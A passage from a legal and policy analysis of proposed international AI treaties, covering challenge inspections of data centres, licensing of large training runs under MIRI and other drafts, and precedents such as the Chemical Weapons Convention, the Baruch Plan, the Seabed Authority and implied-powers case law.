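The host cannot veto an inspection, but the convention's rules on *managed access* let it protect its secrets while inspectors work. Inspectors may check vehicles leaving the site while the two sides negotiate its boundary. The host must let them inside within 108 hours of their arrival in the country. It may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and log off computers. It may ask inspectors to choose rooms at random instead of seeing all of them, and may limit sample analysis to whether a banned chemical is present. If it withholds something, it must make every reasonable effort to answer the inspectors' question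 in another way. By ratifying, a state therefore agrees to let inspectors resolve the suspicion but keeps some control over how they do it.

### Nobody has asked

No party has requested a challenge inspection in more than 29 years. Andersson Sundén and colleagues argue that this is because states do not request one when the suspected violator has a great power as its patron. That is part of the explanation, but states also hesitate to accuse countries that have no such patron.

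A government that accuses another of a violation may have to reveal how it got its information, and it may be wrong. In 1993, before the Chemical Weapons Convention was in force, the United States accused a Chinese cargo ship, the *Yinhe*, of carrying chemical weapons ingredients to Iran. Saudi and American experts searched the ship at a Saudi port and found none, and China has brought up the incident ever since. Accusing another government also invites a request to inspect the accuser's own sites, so governments with military laboratories prefer not to go first.

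Milder methods than a challenge inspection are also available. The OPCW investigated chemical attacks in Syria through a fact-finding mission that the Syrian government had agreed to. In 2021, 45 parties sent Russia formal questions about the poisoning of the opposition leader Alexei Navalny. Russia gave no satisfactory answer, and a challenge inspection was the obvious next step.

The right to request an inspection may deter cheating even though it has never been used, because a state considering hiding a weapons plant must consider that someone might request one. No one knows how much this has deterred states, so an AI agency should not rely on it heavily.

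### What inspectors would see in a data centre

Under the nuclear model without an additional protocol, AI inspectors would visit the data centres a state had declared. Under the chemical weapons model, they could also visit undeclared sites, such as an unmarked warehouse. They would look at much the same things in either place, and the host would have good reasons to limit what they saw. Scher and colleagues list leaks of sensitive information among the risks of their proposed agreement.

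| Evidence | What it could show | What the host would shield | Possible managed access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Number and connections, and so the largest run the site could carry out | Layout, military equipment | Inspectors count racks they choose at random, with other equipment covered |
| Logs | Which jobs ran, for how long and on how many chips | Customers' identities and business | The operator replaces names with codes |
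| Code | Whether a job trained a model or merely ran one | Training methods that rivals would like to have | Inspectors read it on a machine in the building and take no copies |
| Weights | Whether the finished model matches the declared run | The model itself | A sealed computer compares the files and reports only a match or a mismatch |

The last entry is the closest equivalent to testing a sample only for banned chemicals, but it would be harder to trust. Chemists from both sides can agree on how a sarin test works, whereas each side would worry that the other had tampered with the sealed computer. Engineers would have to build it jointly, starting well before anyone needed it.

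Andersson Sundén and colleagues see a deeper difference. Sarin has no civilian use, while the same chips can train a medical model or a cyberweapon, so inspectors may have to judge whether a capability is dangerous. If the limit is set in FLOP, they can avoid much of that judgement by multiplying the number of chips by the hours of use. But they must first find out whether the chips were training a new model or running an old one, and Scher and colleagues propose that monitoring start with that question.

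The delay before inspectors enter would cause more trouble than secrecy. If an AI treaty copied the timetable of the Chemical Weapons Convention, the operator of a Norwegian warehouse holding 1,000 undeclared H100s could have 120 hours between the first notice and entry. At full speed, the chips would perform about 4×10^23 operations in that time, forty times the level at which the MIRI drafts require approval. The operator could also finish a run already under way, send the weights abroad and wipe the disks. A 100-gigabit-per-second connection would carry a terabyte in under a minute and a half, so watching for lorries leaving the site would do little to stop the transfer.

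An AI treaty would need shorter notice of inspections than the chemical weapons treaty, because a deleted log may leave no trace, while traces of a nerve agent can remain in a building for a long time. Even 24 hours' notice would give the warehouse time for about 9×10^22 operations. The treaty would also need a duty to preserve records from the moment an inspection is requested, and ideally chips that keep a tamper-resistant record of their use.

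### Who approves the visit

Both MIRI drafts provide for challenge inspections. Scher and colleagues describe these inspections as one of several ways to find hidden chips, along with intelligence work, supply-chain records, power monitoring and whistleblowers. The drafts differ on who must agree before inspectors set out.

Under the September 2025 draft, a majority of the agency's council could approve an inspection in Nevada or Inner Mongolia against the wishes of the government concerned. The state would have consented by ratifying the treaty, as under the Chemical Weapons Convention. But an accused state could avoid inspection more easily than under that convention. It would need only enough allies on the council to prevent a majority, whereas stopping a chemical weapons inspection requires three-quarters of the council to vote against it.

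The November draft requires the agreement of both the United States and China for an inspection. If they suspected India, they could send inspectors without its consent, but if the United States suspected a site in China, the inspection would need China's approval. The two powers would therefore keep the right to refuse inspections, which every other party would give up on joining. The nuclear-weapon states have a similarly privileged position under the NPT, but the United States and China would also hold most of what is worth inspecting.

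Defenders of the November draft could answer that neither power would accept anything else. The two governments would also keep watching each other with satellites and spies, and refusing an inspection would be evidence of a violation. If China blocked an inspection, the United States could prepare to withdraw. That threat might keep both governments in compliance for a while, but a dispute over a single warehouse could also end the agreement.

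The 1987 treaty that banned American and Soviet medium-range missiles is a better precedent for two rivals than a right to inspect after an accusation. Under the treaty, thirty American inspectors lived next to a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk for thirteen years and watched what came out of the gate, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. Neither side had to accuse the other before inspecting, because its inspectors were already there. Permanent American teams at the largest Chinese data centres, and Chinese teams at American ones, would make the veto in the November draft less important, though they would not help with hidden sites.

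Other countries might object to American and Chinese inspectors. Andersson Sundén and colleagues studied 99 verification mechanisms in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015. In bilateral treaties, the parties carried out inspections themselves 95% of the time, while multilateral treaties used an international body's inspectors in 47.4% of cases. The November draft is unusual in asking most of the world to accept inspections controlled by two of its parties. India could less easily dismiss an international staff's findings as American or Chinese politics.

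### Inspections without an accuser

If states will not accuse one another, a treaty could use monitoring data to trigger challenge inspections instead. Andersson Sundén and colleagues developed a proposal of this kind after a two-day research event at Uppsala University in April 2026. A Global AI Monitoring Network would collect data on electricity grids, chip exports and cloud computing use, along with measurements that operators supply voluntarily. Inspectors would routinely visit the largest facilities. An anomaly in the data, such as a power draw that no declared activity explained, would automatically trigger a challenge inspection.

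Under the proposal, an anomaly in a power grid could trigger an inspection without an accusation from another government, but the inspection would still need the host state's consent. The anomaly alone gives foreign officials no right to enter a building, so each party would have to agree, when it ratifies, to admit inspectors after a specified reading. Parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention have already given similar advance consent, although those inspections must be requested by another government.

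The agency would also need consent to collect some of its data. Satellites can observe a site without it, but grid records and cloud data belong to companies and governments. Operators who supply measurements voluntarily can stop at any time. The treaty would have to either require the important data or treat gaps in them as anomalies, and the second option would leave operators little real choice about supplying them.

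The inspections a state had agreed to would depend on the formula that defines an anomaly. Andersson Sundén and colleagues leave its calibration for later work, and the number of inspections could vary widely. If the network checked 500 sites every week and gave a false alarm in one check out of a hundred, it would trigger 260 groundless inspections a year, many of them perhaps at cryptocurrency mines or factories. If the agency's staff could adjust the formula on their own, they could raise that number to 2,600 without asking the parties. The parties would then be in the same position as Norway when the Director-General cuts the cap overnight.

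The proposal borrows partly from the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, whose organisation runs a worldwide network of sensors for detecting nuclear explosions. Under that treaty, governments decide whether a suspicious signal leads to an inspection. A party must request one, and at least 30 of the 51 members of the council must approve it.

Great powers might accept automatic inspections if they could stop the absurd ones. The treaty could put the formula that triggers inspections in an annex that only the parties can change. It could also let the council cancel an inspection within twelve hours by a three-quarters vote of its members, with the state concerned not voting. A great power could still physically turn inspectors away, but it would be breaking an obligation it had accepted and could not blame a rival for requesting the inspection.

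## The power to license training runs

Inspectors who find an illegal training run report it, and governments then decide what to do. A licensing agency would instead decide before a run starts whether it may go ahead. A licence is permission to do something the law otherwise forbids, so an AI treaty that required licences would ban even runs that nobody considers dangerous until the agency approved them.

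The power to license training runs takes more authority from a state than the power to inspect them. If Norway admits inspectors to a data centre, it still decides whether the company there may train its model. If the treaty requires a licence from the agency, Norway can still stop the run under its own law, but it can no longer allow the run by itself. Delays are also more disruptive under licensing, because a run can continue when inspectors are late but can't start without a licence. A run of 10^23 FLOP on 100 H100s takes about 12 days at full speed, so waiting a month for permission would more than triple the length of the project.

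The published proposals disagree about who should have the power to license training runs. They variously propose an international agency, two foreign governments, or the state's own regulator with an agency checking its work.

### An agency that decides

MIRI's September 2025 draft comes closest to direct licensing, because the agency it proposes can refuse any training run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. Each party consents in advance by ratifying, and its government must then enforce a refusal even if it disagrees. The company planning the run has not consented, so national law has to bind it.

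How much a state has agreed to depends mostly on the agency's grounds for refusing a licence. If the agency could refuse only runs that exceeded a cap or used a banned technique, a parliament could roughly predict the agency's decisions before ratifying. If the agency could refuse any run that posed an "unacceptable risk", the parliament would be letting it make a judgement on which scientists disagree.

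It is less clear who would be responsible for a bad decision. Suppose the agency approves a Norwegian run, and criminals use the finished model to shut down hospitals in Poland. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, concluded in 2011 that an international organisation is responsible for its own breaches of international law. But a treaty that lets the agency approve runs does not guarantee that every approval will be wise, so Poland might struggle to identify a rule that the agency had broken. Poland would also struggle to find a court to hear its claim, because only states can be parties to cases at the ICJ and national courts usually grant international organisations immunity.

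A claim against Norway would be easier to make. In *Corfu Channel* (1949), the ICJ held that a state must not knowingly let others use its territory to violate the rights of other states. Norway would reply that it had relied on the agency's approval. This defence is decent but incomplete, because Norway kept the power to stop the run.

### Two foreign signatures

Under the November 2025 draft by Scher and colleagues, every run above 10^22 FLOP needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors, either of whom can refuse or demand changes. The rule also applies to the United States and China, so a Chinese inspector could stop an American company's run in Texas.

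Every party consents to this very broad power by ratifying. The inspectors must check that the code uses only techniques from an approved list, but the draft does not limit refusals to that ground. The company must give the technical body access to all its training code and data, and the technical body shares information about the run with the United States and China. The technical body can make exceptions for activities it considers safe, such as medical technology or self-driving cars, and can presume approval for them. The draft does not settle whether such a project would still need the two signatures.

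Responsibility is easier to assign here than under direct licensing. The inspectors represent their governments, and a state is responsible for its officials' conduct, so a Chinese inspector's refusal is an act of China. But Norway would still have to show that the refusal broke a rule. Since the draft lists no permitted grounds for refusal, Norway could argue only that China had acted in bad faith, which is hard to prove.

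The United States and China would have a better remedy than a lawsuit. If China delayed American training runs to win a concession on tariffs, the United States could delay Chinese runs in return. Norway has no inspectors in Texas or Shanghai, so it could not retaliate this way.

A state has accepted a foreign veto on its own soil before. From the late 1950s until 1963, Britain hosted sixty American Thor missiles under an agreement with Washington that required a British and an American officer each to turn a key before a launch. But the warheads belonged to the United States, which gave it an obvious claim to a say in their use. Neither the United States nor China could make that claim about a model that a Norwegian company was building with its own data.

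### Certifying the regulator

A third design leaves licensing to states. Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, propose an International AI Organization that would certify countries instead of companies or projects. It would check whether a country's laws met an international standard and whether its regulator could enforce them. The country would then license its own companies.

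Under the proposal, a certified state would require licences for large training runs (the suggested threshold is 10^24 FLOP), for companies that train models at that scale, and for data centres with more than about 1,000 suitable chips. A data centre could lose its licence for renting computing power to an unlicensed firm, so a company that avoided its own regulator would have trouble finding anywhere to train.

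Participating states would enforce the system through trade. They would refuse to import products that depend on AI from uncertified countries, and might stop selling chips to those countries. Trager and colleagues model this on aviation. ICAO audits how well each country supervises its airlines, but it cannot ground a plane. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can bar a country's airlines from operating in the United States if the country's oversight falls short of ICAO's standards.

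Because the pressure comes from each importer's own laws, Trager and colleagues argue that states would not need to grant the organisation specific powers by treaty. It could even be a private non-profit, like the body that manages the internet's domain names. A state that asked for certification would consent to an audit, and if it failed, it would lose trade but would not breach any treaty. That makes the scheme much easier to join. It also lets a state with a large home market and its own chips ignore the organisation without breaching a treaty.

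Responsibility stays with the state that issued the licence. Small countries could ask the organisation to monitor their companies for them, but they would still impose any penalties themselves. The system's weakness is that every country depends on the regulator closest to the company. The FAA approved the Boeing 737 MAX in 2017, and other countries relied on its work. After two crashes that killed 346 people, China grounded the aircraft on 11 March 2019, two days before the United States did. China could act first because each country had kept the right to make its own decision. That right would be less useful against a dangerous model whose weights have leaked, because the model cannot be recalled.

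Trager and colleagues' design also protects secrets by leaving the closest supervision to the home regulator. They think an international body scrutinising the most advanced companies would probably spread those companies' techniques. Two of the twelve authors worked at Microsoft, which would have welcomed this arrangement, but the concern is real.

A larger gap is that the design covers only civilian AI. It leaves out systems built under a government's direct authority for military or intelligence purposes, so a government could avoid the licence by moving a run into its defence ministry. The draft by Scher and colleagues closes this gap by banning unapproved runs by governments as well as companies.

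Belfield's proposal lies in between. It leaves any approval of runs to national regulators, which already approve rocket launches and some high-risk biological experiments, but his agency would monitor individual companies and data centres as well as national systems. He describes the difference between his design and Trager's as a spectrum, and he expects the agency to begin with American allies and without China.

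| Design | Who consents | To what | Who answers for a bad decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct licensing | Every party, by ratifying | The agency's future decisions on single runs | The agency in theory, the host state more probably |
| Two signatures | Every party, by ratifying | Approval or refusal by American and Chinese inspectors | The United States or China, if a party can show a breach |
| Certification | Any state that wants a certificate, with or without a treaty | Audits of its laws and its regulator | The state that issued the licence |

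### The Baruch Plan

Governments have discussed worldwide licensing of a dangerous technology before. On 14 June 1946 Bernard Baruch presented a US plan for atomic energy to a new UN commission, in a speech published as *The Baruch Plan* (1946).

According to *The Manhattan Project*, a history of the bomb, the plan would have created an international authority to control every activity dangerous to world security and to license and inspect all other nuclear projects. So the plan used licences mainly for the safer work. Its drafters did not trust licences to contain the most dangerous activities, such as making bomb material, and wanted the authority to own or manage those itself.

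Baruch also wanted penalties for violations. His list of five offences, which Australia's foreign minister sent home in *Evatt to Chifley and Makin*, included running a dangerous project without a licence or against its terms. The earlier American report he built on had no such penalties, as the U.S. Department of Energy notes. Baruch insisted that no state should be able to veto the penalties in the Security Council. He conceded that the subject "goes straight to the veto power", which the UN Charter had given the five permanent members only a year before.

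The legal basis would have been express consent. The commission's December 1946 report recommended creating the system by "a treaty or convention", according to a note to *Australian Delegation, United Nations to Department of External Affairs*. The Soviet Union would have had to ratify the treaty, thereby agreeing in advance to punishment it could not block. States may lawfully make such a promise. But Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, argued that the plan violated the Charter, and his objection had some merit for the harshest penalties. The parties could have agreed among themselves to cut off trade with an offender, though using force as punishment would still have required the Security Council's approval.

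On 30 December the commission adopted its report by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining (Kihss, 1946, *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0*). The report then went to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The Council asked for a second report in March 1947 (Wilson Center, *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*), and the plan was never carried out.

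The veto was only one of the obstacles. The Americans would have kept their bombs until the controls were working, while Gromyko wanted disarmament first. Five days after Baruch's speech, he proposed a treaty to ban atomic weapons and destroy the existing ones, as Smith (1946), the American ambassador in Moscow, told Washington. Soviet diplomats also objected that the authority would decide by majority vote, and that the United States could always count on the majority. Meanwhile, Soviet scientists were working on a bomb, which they tested in August 1949. Baruch's manner made agreement harder. Time's *Atomic Age* complained that he treated the slightest suggested change as an outrage, and most of the commission's members at first opposed his demand for an immediate vote. But even a more flexible negotiator probably could not have persuaded Stalin to stop work on the bomb.

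An AI treaty could face the same objection about who gets to keep an advantage. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, companies could go on using existing models, so the country that was ahead when the treaty began would keep its best systems, much as the United States would have kept its bombs for a time. Scher and colleagues expect the United States to lose its lead eventually, which might make the terms easier for China to accept. Their draft also gives China the veto that Baruch refused to let the Soviet Union keep. This answers Gromyko's complaint for China, but India or France could still make it in almost the same words.

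### Mining rights on a seabed that nobody owns

Unlike the authority Baruch proposed, the International Seabed Authority was actually created. The 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea set it up to manage mining on the ocean floor beyond any country's jurisdiction. It has about 170 members and is based in Jamaica.

The Authority's power comes from the legal status of the seabed. The convention calls the area and its minerals "the common heritage of mankind". Under Article 137, no state may claim sovereignty there, and the rights to the minerals belong to humanity as a whole, on whose behalf the Authority acts. A company that wants to mine must therefore have a contract with the Authority and the sponsorship of a state that has joined the convention. By 2025 the Authority had signed about thirty exploration contracts, but it had not approved commercial mining because its members had not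 finished the rules.

The convention originally gave the Authority much more power. The Authority could limit production, require companies to transfer technology, and run its own mining company, partly funded by member states. A later conference could have changed the mining system by a three-quarters majority, and the changes would have bound every party once three-quarters of them had ratified. Ronald Reagan refused to sign, and most other industrial countries stayed out too. By late 1993 the convention had the sixty ratifications it needed, but nearly all came from developing countries, which lacked the money and technology to mine.

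Governments fixed this with a second treaty, adopted in July 1994, a few months before the convention took effect. It removed the production limits and the compulsory technology transfer, excused states from funding the Authority's mining company, and abolished the power to impose changes on a minority. It also guaranteed a council seat to the country with the world's largest economy, which would be the United States if it joined.

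States consented to the new terms in unusual ways. Any state that has ratified the convention since the 1994 agreement has automatically accepted both texts, and the agreement prevails where they conflict. A state that had already ratified the convention could accept the agreement tacitly, by signing it and not objecting within a year. States that had voted for the agreement at the UN applied it provisionally unless they gave notice that they would not. Germany, Japan, France and Britain all joined within a few years. The United States signed the agreement and took part provisionally until 1998, but the Senate has never approved either treaty.

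The 1994 agreement also protects applicants. If the Authority's expert commission recommends a contract, the council can reject it only by a two-thirds majority that includes a majority within each of its groups of states. If the council does not act within a set period, normally sixty days, the contract counts as approved. A company with a state sponsor can challenge a refusal before a special chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea, but the chamber may not replace the Authority's judgement with its own. Similar rules would help protect an AI company facing a refusal under either MIRI draft.

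In a 2011 opinion prompted by Nauru, the Seabed Disputes Chamber said that a state must supervise the companies it sponsors with due diligence. The company is liable for damage it wrongfully causes, and the International Seabed Authority for its own wrongful acts. A sponsoring state that took all reasonable measures owes nothing, even if the company cannot pay. The judges recognised that some damage could therefore go uncompensated. If an AI treaty copied this arrangement, Norway would at least know what it had to do to escape liability for an approved run. But few companies could pay for a disaster on the scale that MIRI fears, so the gap in compensation would matter more than it does for seabed mining.

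### The American permits

The United States has had its own law on deep seabed mining since 1980, and in 1984 it issued four exploration licences under that law without going through any international body. The licences attracted little attention for decades because mining at such depths was too expensive.

The dispute became serious on 24 April 2025, when President Trump ordered officials to speed up permits under the 1980 law, including for areas beyond national jurisdiction. Within days, the American subsidiary of The Metals Company, a Canadian firm, applied for a permit. The company already held exploration contracts with the Authority through subsidiaries that Nauru and Tonga sponsored. In 2021 Nauru had used a clause in the 1994 agreement that gave the Authority two years to finish its mining rules, but the deadline passed in July 2023 with the rules unfinished.

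The United States argues that the convention's rules on contracts do not bind it because it never joined, and that mining is one of the freedoms all states enjoy on the high seas. In the 1980 law, the United States also disclaims sovereignty over the seabed.

The Authority's secretary-general, Leticia Carvalho, replied that no state may mine outside the convention's system, even if it has not joined. Her side can cite a 1970 UN declaration that nobody may appropriate the deep seabed, which the United States voted for and no country voted against. There is a good case that the ban on appropriation is now customary law. The United States also signed the 1994 agreement, so it must not defeat that treaty's purpose unless it has made clear that it will not join.

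The American position is weakest on ownership, because it is hard to argue that a country may grant exclusive rights to a seabed that belongs to everyone. It is strongest on procedure, because it is hard to see how customary law could oblige a non-party to apply to the Authority and wait for its council to vote. In any case, an American permit is less valuable than a contract from the Authority. It cannot keep a Chinese company off the same patch of seabed, and parties to the convention must not recognise rights acquired outside its system, which could make the metal hard to sell.

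### From the seabed to a data centre

The seabed precedent does not apply to a data centre in Virginia. When the International Seabed Authority grants or refuses a contract, it makes a decision that no government had the right to make. The data centre is under United States sovereignty, so an agency could license a training run there only with American consent. Calling advanced AI a common heritage of humanity would not change that.

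The incentives also differ. A mining company wants a contract from the Authority because investors will not finance a mine if somebody else can dig in the same place. An AI company already owns its chips, and a licence would only lift a ban that the treaty had imposed. The agency would have to offer something more, such as access to new chips, before anyone wanted its approval. A state that lost patience with the agency, as the United States did with the Seabed Authority, could withdraw from the treaty and issue licences for its own territory, without needing a legal theory about the high seas.

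The 1994 bargain is the part of the precedent that does apply to an AI agency. The Authority's founders gave it wide powers, but the countries able to mine did not join until the bargain removed most of those powers. An AI agency would depend at least as much on the two states that host most of the computing power.

The Baruch Plan's authority would have operated on sovereign territory, which makes the plan a closer legal precedent. If the Soviet Union had ratified such a treaty, the licences would have been lawful there. But no state ratified one, so the plan is evidence only that the idea is legally possible.

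The Montreal Protocol provides a better example. It required industrialised countries to stop producing and importing methyl bromide, a pesticide that damages the ozone layer, by 2005, except for "critical uses" that the other parties approved. American strawberry and tomato growers still wanted it, so their government had to nominate an amount, which a technical committee reviewed before the parties decided. In 2004 the parties allowed the United States about 8,900 tonnes for the following year, less than it had asked for. This was in effect a licence for farming on American soil, and the United States accepted the procedure because it had ratified the rules that created it. In 2006 an American court considering one of these exemptions declined to treat the parties' decisions as domestic law.

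The parties approved a national total for methyl bromide and left the US government to divide it among farmers. An AI treaty could do the same by giving each state a yearly allowance of training compute, which its own regulator would distribute. Norway would then need foreign approval once a year instead of once for every run, and no foreign inspector would have to read a Norwegian company's code before work could begin. However, a tonne of methyl bromide does about the same damage to the ozone layer whichever farmer uses it, while an allowance of 10^24 FLOP could train a hundred small models or one large one, and it is the large one that worries people. The treaty would therefore need a cap on each run as well as a yearly total.

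## Express and implied powers of an international body

American tomato growers needed foreign approval for methyl bromide because the Montreal Protocol expressly set out that procedure, but drafters can't always be so thorough. By 2030, AI developers will probably use methods that a treaty written in 2027 does not mention, and the agency's lawyers will want to argue that the power to inspect them is implied by the powers the treaty grants. How much power that argument could justify depends largely on a few advisory opinions, in which international judges answered questions from international bodies. These opinions are not formally binding, but later courts usually follow them.

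An international organisation starts with only the powers its members give it, whereas a state needs no permission to act and judges do not presume limits on its freedom. Lawyers call this principle attributed powers or speciality. *Notes on the Attributed Powers of International Organizations* (Gadkowski, 2024) adds that an organisation cannot confer powers on itself. It may still have implied powers, which its founding treaty does not mention but which it needs for the tasks the treaty gives it. Courts have disagreed about how strong that need must be.

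### Two authorities on one river

European governments set up the European Commission of the Danube in 1856 to keep the river's mouth navigable. Its officials made shipping rules, collected tolls and fined captains inside what became Romania. In the 1920s Romania denied that the Commission could police shipping or judge offences on a short stretch further upstream, between Galatz and Braila. Britain, France and Italy disagreed, and the League of Nations asked the Permanent Court of International Justice for an opinion.

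In December 1927 the Permanent Court of International Justice sided with the European Commission of the Danube. It reasoned that when two independent authorities work in the same area, their jurisdictions can be separated only by defining the functions of each. The Commission was "an international institution with a special purpose", so it had only the functions that its 1921 statute gave it, but it could exercise them to their full extent unless the statute restricted them. For an AI agency, the right to exercise its functions fully is nearly as important as the limit on what those functions are. If a treaty lets inspectors count chips and sets no limit on when, the host state cannot restrict inspections to weekdays.

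The same court had already let the International Labour Organization (ILO) go slightly beyond its founding text. The ILO existed to protect workers, but its 1925 ban on night baking also covered bakery owners who baked their own bread. In 1926 the judges held that the ILO could regulate the owners' work incidentally, as part of protecting their employees. As Gadkowski summarises the reasoning, states that agreed on a body's purposes would hardly have wanted to keep it from achieving them, and would have written down any limits they intended. In 1922, however, the judges had ruled that the ILO could not take up farming methods as a subject in their own right.

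### The murder of a UN mediator

On 17 September 1948, members of Lehi, a Jewish militant group, killed Count Folke Bernadotte, the UN's mediator in Palestine, in Israeli-controlled Jerusalem. The UN wanted compensation, but its Charter did not mention a right to bring claims against governments, and Israel was not yet a member. The General Assembly asked the ICJ whether the UN could bring such a claim.

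In *Reparation for Injuries* (1949), the judges agreed unanimously that the UN could claim for its own losses, and held by eleven votes to four that it could also claim for the harm to the victim and his family. The majority reasoned that the UN has powers "by necessary implication as being essential to the performance of its duties", and that it would struggle to send people on dangerous missions if they had to rely on their own governments for protection. Israel paid compensation in 1950.

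Green Hackworth, the American judge, dissented on whether the organisation could bring a claim for the victim. "Powers not expressed cannot freely be implied," he wrote. In his view, a court may add only what the organisation needs to use a power that its treaty expressly grants. He saw no such need here, because Bernadotte's own country, Sweden, could bring the claim. Sarooshi (2003) explains in *Some Preliminary Remarks on the Conferral by States of Powers* that Hackworth would not derive powers from the organisation's functions or purpose.

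The two tests can give very different results. If a treaty gave an agency the duty of keeping AI safe and one express power, to collect declarations of chips, the 1949 majority could infer the powers required to keep AI safe, while Hackworth would infer only those required to collect declarations, which might be hiring staff and maintaining a secure database.

### A presumption in the organisation's favour

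The UN sent troops to Egypt after the Suez crisis of 1956 and to the Congo in 1960. Several members, including the Soviet Union and France, refused to pay for one or both operations, and the General Assembly asked the ICJ whether the costs were expenses of the UN that members had to share.

In *Certain Expenses* (1962), the International Court of Justice held by nine votes to five that the costs of UN peacekeeping operations in the Congo and the Middle East were "expenses of the Organization" under Article 17(2) of the Charter. The Court said that when the UN takes action "appropriate for the fulfilment of one of the stated purposes", the action is presumed to be within its powers. A state that objects must rebut this presumption, and the organisation does not have to prove that the action was essential. The Court also accepted that each UN organ must, at least at first, determine its own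 jurisdiction, because the Charter gives no court the power to review such decisions.

This is the most generous of the tests. Bohdan Winiarski, the Court's president, objected in dissent that the Charter states its purposes in very wide terms, and that an organisation may not pursue them by whatever means it chooses. He had a point, because nearly any act could count as serving peace, or AI safety. But the majority conceded that the UN's powers have limits, and stressed that the force in Egypt was there with Egypt's consent. They were also deciding who should pay for the troops, and did not hold that a country must admit foreign officials because their visit would serve a good purpose.

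### Why the WHO got no answer

In 1993 the World Health Assembly asked the ICJ whether a state that used nuclear weapons in war would breach international law, including the WHO's constitution, given the effects on health and the environment. The Court can answer a UN agency's question only if the question falls within the agency's field. In July 1996 the judges decided, by eleven votes to three, that this one did not, and declined to answer.

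The International Court of Justice accepted that the WHO could study the health effects of nuclear weapons and prepare for them. But this work would be the same whether or not an attack was lawful, so a power to address legality was not a "necessary implication" of the WHO's constitution. The WHO's objective, the highest possible level of health for all peoples, is extremely broad, but it did not give the organisation every power that might serve it. The health assembly's vote to ask the question did not establish the power either, because the vote had met opposition and could not show that the members agreed. On the same day the Court answered a similar question from the General Assembly, whose remit covers almost any subject.

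Gadkowski quotes the Finnish scholar Viljam Engström's remark that finding more and more implied powers, at least for the UN, "had started to look almost automatic". In the 1996 opinion, the judges repeated that organisations have implied powers and found only that the WHO did not need the power in question, so some commentators go too far in reading the opinion as the end of that period. Gadkowski thinks an organisation confined to its express powers would be "incapacitated". For an AI agency he is probably right, because no drafter can list every file an inspector might need. But after 1996 the agency would have to connect each implied power to its particular task, and a general appeal to safety would not be enough.

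### Lending a power or giving it away

Even when an agency clearly has a power, states may have given it up on quite different terms. Sarooshi, an Oxford law professor, complains that courts and commentators use words such as "delegation", "transfer" and "authorization" interchangeably, which hides who controls the power and who is responsible for its use. Two years later, in his book *International Organizations and Their Exercise of Sovereign Powers*, he distinguished three main relationships.

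In an *agency* relationship (a legal term unrelated to the AI agency), the organisation acts for a state and under its control. It can change the state's legal position towards others, but it must act mainly in the state's interest and stop when the state tells it to. The state is responsible for what the organisation does. Norway would have this relationship with the International AI Organization proposed by Trager and colleagues if it asked the organisation to monitor Norwegian companies on its behalf.

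In a *delegation*, the organisation uses the power at its own discretion, but the state can revoke the power and may also keep using it. A right to inspect Norwegian data centres would normally be a delegation. The agency would choose the sites, and Norway's own inspectors could also visit them.

In a *transfer*, the state must accept the organisation's decisions as binding and may lose the right to decide for itself. The September 2025 MIRI draft would transfer part of Norway's licensing power to an agency that can refuse a training run. The draft's difficult conditions for leaving would make the transfer hard to undo.

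Treaties do not always fit these categories. Under the UN Charter, the Security Council acts on behalf of the UN's members, which resembles an agency relationship, but no ordinary member can give it instructions. Sarooshi's distinction is still useful to a parliament deciding whether to ratify, because "giving the agency power over training" could describe any of the three.

States can also give an organisation a power outside its constituent treaty. The 1947 peace treaty with Italy left the future of Italy's African colonies to Britain, France, the United States and the Soviet Union, and then to the UN General Assembly if they could not agree within a year. They did not agree, so the Assembly accepted the task and decided what would happen to Libya, Eritrea and Somalia. Sarooshi identifies two limits on this method. States can give only powers that they have, so the United States and China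 could not authorise an agency to inspect India. The organisation must also be competent to accept the power. He also warns that some treaties that appear to grant a power merely contain a state's consent to one visit or action under a power the organisation already had.

### What "verify training compute" would allow

Suppose an AI treaty sets up an agency with an assembly, a budget and a staff, but defines its task in a single clause: "The Agency shall verify training compute." The treaty, which Norway has ratified, also caps training runs at 10^24 FLOP. Inspectors examining a Norwegian company's latest run want to see the model's weights, read the logs of its inference (the work a finished model does when people use it), interview engineers and, if the numbers look wrong, order the run to stop.

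Under a broad reading, which combines the majority's 1949 test with the 1962 presumption, the relevant questions are whether a power serves the verification of training compute and whether the agency could do that job properly without it. Hackworth's narrow reading allows only what the agency needs to use its express power to verify.

| Request | Broad reading | Narrow reading |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Tests on site, but no copy to take away | No, unless no other evidence is reliable |
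| Inference logs | Times, chips and types of job, but not users' messages | The same records, if nothing else can show that a job was not training |
| Staff interviews | Yes, about the run | Volunteers only |
| An order to stop | No | No |

The inspectors could learn little about training compute from a copy of the weights. For a standard language model, training compute is roughly six times the number of weights times the number of tokens, or word fragments, processed in training. A model with 100 billion weights trained on one trillion tokens took about 6×10^23 FLOP, which is under the cap. A model of the same size trained on ten trillion tokens took about 6×10^24 FLOP, well over the cap.

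The weights are more useful for checking the company's account of the run. Inspectors could take two versions saved at different points in the run, repeat the training steps between them and see whether the results match. A broad reading would support that test, since chip logs are easier to fake. But inspectors could run the test on a machine in the building, so the agency could not claim that it needed a copy of the weights. Under the narrow reading, the agency would have to show that the logs were not enough to check the company's account. Its case might weaken over time, because better tamper-resistant chips would make the weights less necessary.

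Norway would first argue that inspectors cannot demand inference logs because the clause mentions only training. The argument is fair, but it would let a company disguise training as inference. Suppose a company has 10,000 H100s and declares that it uses a tenth of them for training and the rest for inference. At full speed, the chips declared for inference could pass 10^24 FLOP in about 31 hours. If inspectors had to take the company's word about those chips, they could not verify its training compute. So even Hackworth's test would probably let them see when each job ran, how many chips it used and whether it changed any weights, provided they had no other way to find out.

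The agency would have no implied-powers argument for reading what users typed, because the content of a conversation does not affect how much arithmetic went into training the model. The WHO's question to the International Court of Justice about the legality of nuclear weapons had a similar problem. Developers now often train a model by having it produce many answers, grading them and adjusting the weights. Producing the answers looks just like inference, and whether it counts as training compute depends on a definition that the treaty lacks. Under the broad reading of implied powers, the agency would count it, since otherwise developers could move much of a training run outside the agency's oversight.

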